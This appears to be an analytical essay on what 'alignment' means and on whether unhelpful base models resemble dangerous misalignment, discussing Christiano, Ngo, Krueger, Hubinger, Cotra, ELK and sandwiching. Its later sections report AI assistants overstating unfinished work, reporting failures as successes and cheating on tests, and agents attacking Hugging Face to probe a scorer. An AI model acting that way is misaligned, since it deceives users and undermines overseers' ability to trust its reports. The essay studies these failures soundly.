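Christiano had a different worry in 2022, that companies might use alignment techniques to make their systems "extremely conservative and inoffensive" and then present them as successes. People who found these systems frustrating might come to think that alignment was about making AI inoffensive, and turn against alignment altogether.

One commenter replied that this was already happening. Stability AI had delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual images. Users were angry, and the commenter knew of at least one person who had bought expensive hardware to train their own model. Another commenter complained that "alignment" had quickly turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano answered that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT than political correctness.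 Some people made the association he feared, but it's unclear from a few comments how common it was.

Ngo thinks the association is largely accurate. He notes that the main examples of harmful behaviour in one early Anthropic paper concerned gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy", and opinions on gay marriage. A later paper listed six kinds of harm in its introduction. Ngo classifies three as ideological (social bias, toxic text and extremist text) and two as common pretexts for censorship (disinformation and falsehoods). Only the sixth, leaking personal information, falls in neither group. This is a rather hostile way to sort them, since people of any politics could object to a model that writes recruitment material for terrorists, and a model that spreads falsehoods fails at honesty whichever side they help.

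In the United States, the political attack seems to have hit the term "AI safety" more than "alignment". According to Krueger, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have used the association between "AI safety" and "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some people in the field now say "AI security" instead. Krueger isn't sure how well the attack has worked, and he doesn't think confusion over "AI safety" has harmed the debate much overall.

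Calling an unhelpful base model misaligned is unlikely to have caused whatever damage was done. The people Christiano had in mind were annoyed by models that refused requests or lectured them. GPT-3 failed to do what it was asked, and the fix was to make it more compliant. Someone who learned the word "alignment" from the moon-landing example would expect an aligned model to be more obliging. People associate alignment with politeness because of the "harmless" part of the standard and the rules companies chose for their products.

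Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, agreed with Christiano's warning but thought Christiano had missed a bigger source of hostility. He thought people who worry about existential risk had made enemies by dismissing those who work on present-day problems such as biased algorithms, recommender systems and self-driving cars. He also argued that the two kinds of work overlap. For example, to make recommender systems good for people, developers would have to distinguish what people want from what they only seem to want, and that would help with more powerful systems too.

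Casper calls his view of the backlash "empirically, overwhelmingly clear", but his evidence is several conversations with people who felt dismissed. A commenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that people who build AI see many critics of current systems as scolds, and that those worried about extinction would be more persuasive if they kept their distance from those critics. Neither offers data on what most people think.

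Christiano's reply to Casper is more useful for deciding how to use the word "alignment". His research group was developing a method for detecting when a model produces an output for unusual internal reasons. The method sounds as if it could prevent car crashes, and he hoped it would have broad uses. But many of his technical choices would look strange to anyone who judged it as a way to make cars safer. Someone might also support the work in the mistaken belief that this was its purpose, and he would feel he had won that support somewhat dishonestly. Research on present and future problems can overlap a great deal, as Casper says, but people still need to know which problem a project is meant to solve.

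### False assurance

Krueger thinks the different uses of "alignment" all make things look safer than they are. One confusion is between making a system aligned and being able to tell that it is aligned. He calls the second task the assurance problem, and thinks it may be much harder than the first. He argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to the company.

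People also confuse tools with agents. A translation app should translate when asked, but it doesn't need to share our values. An agent with lasting control over important decisions would need much better values, because people might not be able to take that control back. Krueger thinks today's systems still work mostly like tools, even those sold as agents, so their success at following instructions is little evidence of how safe it would be to hand over control.

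A base model's unhelpfulness is easy to see. A user can tell whether InstructGPT has explained the moon landing, and OpenAI could keep adjusting the training until it did. But a system with hostile aims would have reason to explain the moon landing just as well, to avoid suspicion. InstructGPT's success therefore shows that developers can correct a failure they can see, but not that they would notice one a system had reason to hide.

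Training could even make the hidden kind harder to notice. The Gradient points out that some of the principles Anthropic published for Claude concern appearances. One asks which response "indicates that its goals are aligned with humanity's wellbeing". A model can satisfy this by writing the right sort of sentence, whatever else is true of it. Base models have always been able to write such sentences, since plenty of benevolent characters appear in their training data. (Anthropic may well have changed its methods since 2023.)

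*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) claims that the confusion seems to be giving much of the AI safety community "a false sense of security", but it names nobody who has been misled. It also explains why companies would concentrate on making products behave well: the work suits the people they already employ, experiments give quick results, funders find it easier to judge, and it makes money. These are good explanations, but they would still apply if everybody called work on helpfulness "instruction following" instead of "alignment".

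Another forum post, *PSA* (2026), says that very few people in AI safety work directly on making sure superintelligent systems follow human values or instructions. It lists a handful of groups and leaves out most work on evaluating models, restricting what they can do, and understanding how they go wrong. A commenter found these exclusions arbitrary, because the post counted one speculative project on the inner workings of models but not others that build on existing methods. The total depends on which sense of "alignment" is used. The post relies on its authors' own knowledge of the field, so it has no earlier figure for comparison.

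At least two prominent researchers use the word "alignment" broadly and remain very worried. When Christiano warned about inoffensive products, he also called existing models misaligned because they often did things their designers didn't want. In the same post, he put the total risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10 to 20 percent.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he spends the rest of the essay arguing that this shouldn't reassure anyone. People can correct today's models because they can still read what the models do and recognise a bad result. They won't be able to do this reliably with systems smarter than they are. The misaligned characters found so far have also been easy to spot because they tend to state their bad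 reasoning openly, and Hubinger expects later ones to hide it better.

His main worry is about training that rewards success on long projects in the real world, such as running a company. Acquiring resources and power helps with almost any such project, so this training could favour systems that seek both. In early 2024, he put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 20–25 percent, and he says developers have hardly begun this kind of training. He put the chance at 10–15 percent for training that accidentally selects for misaligned characters. The danger closest to base models is that enlarging a pretrained model is enough to make it misaligned. He has lowered his estimate for this from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent because pretrained models have kept behaving like predictors as they grew.

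Hubinger's essay shows that one can call current models aligned without becoming complacent, but it isn't evidence that his readers do the same. He adapted it from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, which he may have written because some of them needed persuading.

### Proposed replacements

Several people have suggested new terms to distinguish the problems. The table gives the main proposals and applies each to GPT-3's reply about the moon landing.

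| Proposed terms | The distinction | Where the moon-landing reply belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment and outcome alignment | What a system tries to do, and what results from running it | Intent, if GPT-3 tries to do anything |
| Aimability and goalcraft | Getting AI to do what someone intends, and choosing good goals for it | Aimability |
| Product alignment and superintelligence alignment | Making today's systems do roughly what people ask, and making it safe to build systems far smarter than people | Product |
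| Local alignment and asymptotic alignment | Good behaviour within a known range of conditions, and growing confidence in it as systems do more | Local |
| AI existential safety, or "AI notkilleveryoneism" | Keeping AI from destroying humanity, as against all other problems | Neither term covers it |

Bensinger has given up on getting everyone to agree on what "alignment" means by itself, and recommends adding "intent" or "outcome" when the difference matters. The term "notkilleveryoneism" began as a joke, but Christiano has some sympathy for using it to mean preventing AI from deliberately killing everyone. He would keep "alignment" for intent alignment.

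A commenter on *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* proposed the terms "local" and "asymptotic" because "product" and "superintelligence" describe the systems but don't explain why success with one might not carry over to the other. The post now recommends the new terms as more precise, though another reader found the original pair easier to understand. One objector doubted that the gap between the two problems is as wide as the post claims, and asked why a model with good principles couldn't help build a successor that held them more deeply, and so on up to superintelligence. If that worked, the two problems would be stages of a single one. The reply was that whoever claims this would work should have to show it, which seems fair when a mistake might be irreversible.

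New words may not stay precise for long, because any term that attracts funding and respect will also attract people whose work only partly fits it. Another commenter had tried to resist the broadening of "alignment" and found it hopeless, given how much people stood to gain from it, and thought "Friendly AI" would have been broadened too. The history of "safety" supports this. According to Krueger, researchers broadened "AI safety" around 2015, and others later had to popularise "AI existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning.

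For base models, a simpler option is to describe the problem without a new term, by saying that GPT-3 often fails to follow instructions it could follow. That description is hard to mistake for a statement about extinction, and developers who fix the problem can then claim only that they made the model follow instructions.

### What would show that concern fell

A fairly cheap experiment could test part of the claim. Researchers could give people the same description of an AI model and its behaviour, except that some would read that the developers "aligned" the model and others that they "trained it to follow instructions". The researchers could then ask participants how likely they think the model is to deceive its developers, and how much testing it needs before release. If people who read "aligned" consistently wanted less testing, the word would be giving false assurance, at least in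 the short term.

System cards, the reports developers publish with many new models, could provide another kind of evidence. If a developer cited good scores for helpfulness or politeness as a reason to do fewer tests for deception or sabotage, the confusion would clearly have affected a decision. If developers tested for both kinds of behavior and reported the results separately, the names they used would matter less. Researchers could also check whether models' scores on "alignment" tests simply rise with their general ability. A close correlation would support Ngo's view that the two kinds of research have merged, but it wouldn't show that anyone had become less worried.

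Surveys that asked the same question over many years would measure concern, but they would have trouble isolating the effect of a word. ChatGPT made AI more familiar, more useful and more obviously powerful at about the same time as the broader use of "alignment" spread. Some loss of concern might also be justified. Hubinger gave a lower estimate for pretrained models because their behavior made him less worried about a particular danger, and critics of the word should not object to that.

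None of these critics provides evidence of this sort. They offer personal experience, quotations and plausible accounts of how the confusion might work. Some of what they report suggests that concern rose. Krueger says that most AI researchers once gave the alignment problem no thought, and that many doubted it was real or thought it silly to talk about AI systems having goals. In Krueger's account, this changed with GPT-3, which could do many tasks but had to be taught to act as if it wanted to follow instructions, and the problem became central to the field "almost overnight". Krueger's list of writings also includes an essay whose title refers to the largest AI safety protest in US history, which would be surprising if interest had generally declined. Concern might still have grown more if OpenAI had chosen a different word.

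Ngo's recollections are the best evidence that something went wrong, but they mostly point to causes other than vocabulary. He admits he once downvoted a post criticising the alignment community's attitude to AI companies, and thinks he did it for fear of alienating OpenAI. He also says prestige was a large part of why he joined the company. People with these motives have reason to keep quiet about danger, whatever they call their work.

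The label seems to have made a difference in the case of WebGPT. By Ngo's account, researchers who cared about preventing catastrophe helped build this forerunner of ChatGPT partly because it could be described as alignment. They may have been just as worried as before, but they spent their time on a product.

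## Whether the gap is a small version of more dangerous failures

If an unhelpful model fails in the same way as a dangerous one would, making it helpful is practice for a harder job, and the work on WebGPT may have been worthwhile. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah said he liked the Codex experiment because it seemed to capture what he expects of AI systems that threaten humanity's survival. He expects them to "know" how to do what we want but not to be "motivated" to do it.

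Chen and colleagues had a similar reason for studying the gap. They thought it unlikely to cause much harm in Codex, but they expected misalignment to get worse as models became more capable. If so, researchers can use base models to study, with few resources and little risk, a failure that might otherwise first appear in a system able to do great damage.

The comparison between base models and dangerous systems rests on four claims:

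1. Both fail in the same way, by having an ability and not using it to help.
2. Both fail for the same reason, which is that training rewarded something other than what people want.
3. The methods that fix base models will work on dangerous systems too, or will at least teach researchers how to fix them.
4. The gap grows as models become more capable.

Some of these could be true and others false. Malaria and flu both cause fever, but malaria drugs don't cure flu.

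### Knowing how, without wanting to help

Shah used "know" loosely. He told Adam, a critic who thought he was attributing goals to GPT-3, that it seems reasonable to say Google Maps knows about traffic patterns, and that this doesn't imply it has goals. The word "motivated" caused more trouble, though Shah meant only that Codex isn't motivated to help. Adam found this confusing, because saying that GPT-3 isn't trying to kill anyone suggests that it's the kind of thing that might try.

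Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that GPT-3 could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, because it had taken in so much text about symptoms and remedies. But she said it seemed to "want" to play a "strange improv game" in which it pretended to be a random internet user. She called the problem of getting its best advice a microcosm of the long-term alignment problem.

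It's less certain that GPT-3 could give good health advice than that Codex could write working code. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that GPT-3 might have learned what people say about illness without learning which advice was good. In that case, no prompt could bring out the good advice, and the correct information would have to come from outside the model. The reader guessed that the truth was between this and Cotra's view.

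Even if a base model is able to help, "able to help but not motivated to" covers very different cases. Suppose two bookkeepers can balance a company's accounts but don't. One copies last year's figures, mistakes included, because he thinks that's the job. The other is stealing from the company and wants the accounts to stay muddled. Once someone explains what they want, the first will balance the accounts, while the thief will pretend to and try to keep the auditor away.

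A base model is much more like the copier. The thief is closer to catastrophic goal divergence, in which a capable AI system pursues aims that conflict with human interests, with disastrous and perhaps irreversible results. Stealing for months without getting caught takes a plan that lasts for months, but a base model keeps no goal from one prompt to the next, even if it has just written a villain. Money, influence and extra computers, which are useful to a thief, wouldn't help it continue a paragraph. Retraining GPT-3 didn't require outwitting it, and ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the gap for simple requests.

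METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, grades incidents involving AI agents on two scales in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The first scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and the second measures what it did to avoid detection or hide the evidence. GPT-3's list of requests would score zero on both scales.

These differences are less reassuring if someone builds an agent on a base model. A character can keep an aim for as long as its document lasts, and software that saves an agent's notes can extend the document for days. But the danger would then come from the character's aim, which Shah's description leaves out.

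Shah's description is accurate for both kinds of system, but it explains little about what makes the dangerous kind dangerous. It does give a reason to doubt that models will become helpful just by becoming more capable. Codex could write better code than it gave people, and a more capable predictor could write even better code that it might still not produce when asked.

### Training that rewards the wrong thing

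Base models are unhelpful because their training rewards predicting text, and people want something else. Many of the failures that alignment researchers fear also begin with training that rewards the wrong thing. This similarity is so general that it also applies to a school that teaches only what is in the exam. We learn more by asking how a model could get a better score in each kind of training.

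In pretraining, a model can lower its loss only by predicting better. When people or programs grade its output, it can raise its score either by doing better work or by making its work look better to the grader. A base model that has learned from GitHub makes the same kinds of bugs as programmers, but training it to please reviewers will tend to shift its bugs toward the ones reviewers miss.

Chen and colleagues' example of serious danger belongs to this second kind. They imagined a highly capable model, trained on users' approval, that writes obscure code which looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. A larger Codex would not have been such a model, because Codex wasn't trained on approval. Its gap and the imagined failure share a cause only in the broad sense that both models were trained on objectives that differ from what people want.

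A dangerous system might also learn bad aims from a good objective, which is inner misalignment. The Codex experiment provides no evidence about this, since Codex was doing what its objective rewarded. Cotra wanted researchers to work on cases where both inner and outer misalignment could arise. That is partly why she set aside AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, even though it plays far better than any person. The rules of Go determine who won, so a simple signal can bring out all the program's skill without anyone judging its moves.

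In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), Leonard Dung argues that some language models and some game-playing agents are already misaligned, although they are designed and trained quite differently. He infers that misalignment is the default result of machine learning and can be hard to detect, predict and remedy. He expects more capable systems to be harder to align and able to do more harm.

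Drawing on several kinds of system makes the argument stronger, because it then depends less on whether any one of them resembles a future superintelligence. But unhelpful base models are among its weaker examples. Their gap is easy to see, Chen and colleagues predicted it from the training objective, and a small amount of further training removes much of it. It is also not very alarming that a first attempt at an objective tends to be wrong, since that is true of most engineering. Whether people can notice the error and try again matters more.

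### Fixes that depend on a judge

InstructGPT's training worked because contractors could tell an explanation of the moon landing from a list of essay topics. The same method is weaker when the judges can't see every mistake.

Suppose that half of a model's programs work, 40 percent have obvious bugs, and 10 percent have bugs too subtle for the reviewers to notice. The reviewers reject 90 percent of the programs with obvious bugs and accept everything else. Each round of training scales each kind of program's share in proportion to how often the reviewers accept it. After two rounds, 83 percent of the programs work, fewer than 1 percent have obvious bugs, and 17 percent have subtle ones. The training has helped a lot, but the reviewers will think that more than 99 percent of the programs work, and nearly all the remaining bugs will be too subtle for them to notice.

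Results from Chen and colleagues show that the benefit of extra attempts can depend heavily on having a way to check them. Codex-S, the version of Codex trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7 percent of the HumanEval problems in one attempt. When the researchers generated 100 attempts at each problem and used the tests to pick one that passed, the figure rose to 77.5 percent. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, without using the tests, it rose only to 44.5 percent.

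Of the existing work, Cotra thought *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) came closest to what she wanted. The researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than the posters' own. But when training pushed too hard for a high score from the reward model, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, and the researchers had to add a penalty for straying too far from human examples. They could see the problem because anyone can read a Reddit post and judge a summary of it.

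Cotra proposed "sandwiching" as a way to study what happens when the judges know less than the model. Researchers choose a model that is better at a task than some people but worse than experts, such as a translation model that outperforms someone who knows only English but not someone fluent in English and French. They first train the model with the experts' help to find out how well it can do. Then people who know little French have to get the same performance without that help, perhaps by having models explain unfamiliar words or by dividing the work among many people. Cotra later agreed with a reader that nothing from the experts should enter this second round of training. In that round, the experts only check whether the method worked, which nobody will be able to do when a model knows more than everyone.

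The same reader doubted that this would be easy, because people have struggled with the same problem for centuries. It arises when a business owner who knows no law drafts a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. An owner with legal training usually gets a better contract than the two of them do together. The reader gave an 80 percent chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that trying to solve it might lead to that progress.

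Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who commented on a draft, also thought GPT-3's medical knowledge pointed to a serious problem. Nobody knew where in the network the knowledge was or how to make the model apply it, and he expected everyone to die if that was still true of superhuman systems. But he was more hopeful about looking inside the network than about training it from outside. He thought sandwiching was a different project, because it aims to make a model do better than its training data. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, also preferred research on how language models work internally. For someone with this view, instruction tuning is limited progress, because it changes which answer a model gives but people still can't tell whether that answer is the best the model can give.

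### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a more precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Suppose a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions might produce good footage by tampering with the cameras. The model has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage, but a person watching the predicted footage would see nothing wrong.

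The obvious remedy is to train another component, called a reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. Suppose the cameras watch a warehouse, and the question is whether the goods are still on the shelves. People can supply correct answers for situations they understand, and the reporter can learn to match those answers in two ways. It can become what ARC calls a direct translator, which translates what the model represents about the goods, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers in all the training examples. They disagree only in the cases where people need the reporter, such as when someone has put a photograph of full shelves in front of the camera.

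More careful labelling doesn't solve this. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, if the trainers never make a mistake, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth to saying what the questioner believes. If the trainers do make mistakes, an AI that says what they believe will match their answers better than one that tells the truth.

*ELK prize results*, ARC's report on the prizes it offered for solutions, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The idea is plausible because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, whatever has happened behind the photograph. But a reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without giving any information about the goods. Training might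 well favour this trick when simulating a person is much simpler than translating the model's knowledge.

A base model is rather like a human simulator by design, since its training rewards writing what people would write. When GPT-3 repeats a popular mistake about an illness, it gives the answer a person might give, even if it has the information for a better one. A doctor can spot that mistake and train the model not to repeat it, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about cases where no person can spot the mistake.

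This part of the analogy holds despite the differences between the two bookkeepers. The planning program picks whichever action has the best predicted footage, and the reporter gives the kind of answer that its training favoured. People could still lose everything in the warehouse, or something that mattered more, even if no part of the system is hostile, wants power or resists correction. So a gap between the information a system has and the answers it gives can be dangerous even if the system has no aims, provided that people rely on those answers for something important.

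However, the problem comes from theory. ARC says it aims to solve alignment in the worst case, so it counts a method as failing if anyone can describe a plausible way for it to go wrong. We can't infer from such a description how often training would produce a human simulator in practice.

A fix might also fail to carry over because the situation changes, even when people can judge every answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, discuss tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In their example, the model reads that a company will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead see a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new version, a file explaining how to update the company's models, and people arranging lunch.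 Nobody would tell it that it had a decision to make. They argue that good answers to the questionnaire are poor evidence of what the agent would do, and that alignment training based on such answers has the same weakness. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

### Assistants that look finished

By 2026, the closest thing to the base model's gap was in assistants, after years of improvements in training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the essay about assistants that oversell their work. He often had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 work alone for long periods on hard-to-check tasks.

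In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different method of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model wrote that it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

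It isn't clear that this case meets the 2021 definition of misalignment. The model recognised that the work was incomplete but still didn't finish it when Greenblatt told it to remove the old versions, perhaps because the task was too hard for it. Another of his examples is clearer. An assistant ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the assistant reported that the task was done. Greenblatt later found that the computers didn't work, and it turned out that the assistant had known about the failure. The assistant was capable of passing on the error message, and almost any user would want to hear about it.

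He also found that assistants "barely try at all" on some writing and conceptual work that is very hard to check. So instruction-tuned models still give people less than they can, although the gap now appears mostly in long or difficult tasks.

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He compares what drives the models to subconscious habits combined with motivated reasoning, and doesn't think they have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage their work on purpose. He mostly blames reinforcement learning in which graders couldn't tell good work from work that only looked good. He still thinks the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. More capable systems might learn to protect the appearance of success over increasingly long periods, and taking control from people could become a way to do that.

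Greenblatt's evidence is his own experience and what others told him, and he says his way of using the models probably makes the problem more common than usual. Some people told him the problem was less severe in Codex (OpenAI's current coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name). A reader of Anthropic's own reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would expect very well-behaved models. Anthropic's testing of more typical uses may partly explain the difference, but Greenblatt also suspects that the company fitted its models to its own measures.

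In a forum discussion about handing alignment research over to AI, Wei Dai, who has long written about these subjects, suggested that assistants' lack of effort might be the lesser problem. People notice when an AI isn't trying, even on fairly easy tasks, so there is pressure to fix it. But an AI that tries hard at a very difficult problem and isn't good enough to solve it will make honest mistakes that convince everyone, including itself. If Dai is right, closing the gap between what models can do and what they give people would leave the more serious danger in place.

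### Whether the gap grows with capability

In the 2021 experiment, the gap was larger in larger models, but later comparisons had mixed results. Greenblatt's observations suggest why a trend is hard to identify. He finds misbehaviour most common when a task is close to the limit of what a model can do. As models improve, any fixed set of tasks falls further below that limit, so the models will seem better behaved on those tasks even if they behave just as badly on the hardest work people give them.

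His comparison of Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, has this difficulty. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, but he attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window, which holds 1 million tokens instead of 200,000. He also saw Opus 4.6 cheat much more, in over half of the attempts on some kinds of task. But around the time it came out, he had started giving models harder tasks with no clean way to grade them, which made cheating more likely.

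Anthropic's figures for a later model, Mythos Preview, are a little easier to compare. The model cheated on impossible tasks about 20 percent of the time when clearly told not to. Greenblatt notes that this rate is similar to those of earlier models, and he assumes Anthropic was trying to lower it.

Even so, he expects progress. For tasks as hard relative to the models' abilities as his were, he gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be almost completely gone. But he thought it very likely that something similar would persist where experts often disagree about the quality of the work.

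If he is right, the gap shrinks where people can check the work and persists where they can't, so it doesn't simply grow with capability. But more capable models do more of the work that people can't check. This would still be worrying, although it is a weaker claim than the one Chen and colleagues made in 2021, and it fits the evidence better.

### From pretraining or from reinforcement learning

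Some agents have gone much further than overselling their work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

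These agents were strongly motivated to score well, whereas GPT-3 wasn't seeking approval when it answered the moon landing prompt with a list. Reinforcement learning may be the source of that motive, because it rewards models for scores, but identifying a plausible motive doesn't establish where it came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate what motives drive such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

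For the milder failures that Greenblatt describes, there is more to go on. If an assistant is continuing text as a base model does, its faults should depend on what it has read. If it has learned to satisfy graders, its faults should depend on what graders notice. Several of his observations fit the second account better:

- Opus 4.5 tended to skip the parts of a task where it was more likely to fail and where the omission was hard to detect.
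- Assistants avoided testing whether a whole program worked and wrote narrow tests that they could be fairly sure of passing.
- They made excuses when an AI reviewer told them that something was missing, but responded quickly if a human user even hinted at it.

We wouldn't expect a model that was only imitating human writing to be so sensitive to who was checking.

Other observations look more like the old gap. Assistants that took over a project often failed to mention that an earlier assistant had cheated, partly because its misleading write-up had convinced them. They were continuing a bad document, much as Codex did. They also made excuses that are familiar from human writing, such as a lack of time when there was no deadline. They probably learned these excuses in pretraining, even if reinforcement learning led to the situations where they used them. The work on emergent misalignment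 also suggests that rewarding a model for cheating may bring out a dishonest character it learned from text.

So reinforcement learning is probably the main cause of the newer failures, though pretraining contributes, and the base model's gap is a poor example of them. The gap is still connected to them because developers began grading models' outputs largely to make base models helpful, and a model trained this way can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the work. As a model gets better at the tasks people can grade, they will also ask it to do more tasks that they can't grade.

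Developers could test this explanation by saving copies of a model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and at several points during reinforcement learning. They could give every copy the same unfinished project, with an error message that an honest worker would report, and vary whether the prompt mentions that someone will check the work. If reinforcement learning is responsible, the later copies should hide the error more often, especially when the prompt suggests that the grader will be careless. If the behaviour comes from pretraining, the base model should already hide the error about as often as people do in similar documents, and mentioning a check should change that rate only as much as it does in those documents. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the earlier copies.
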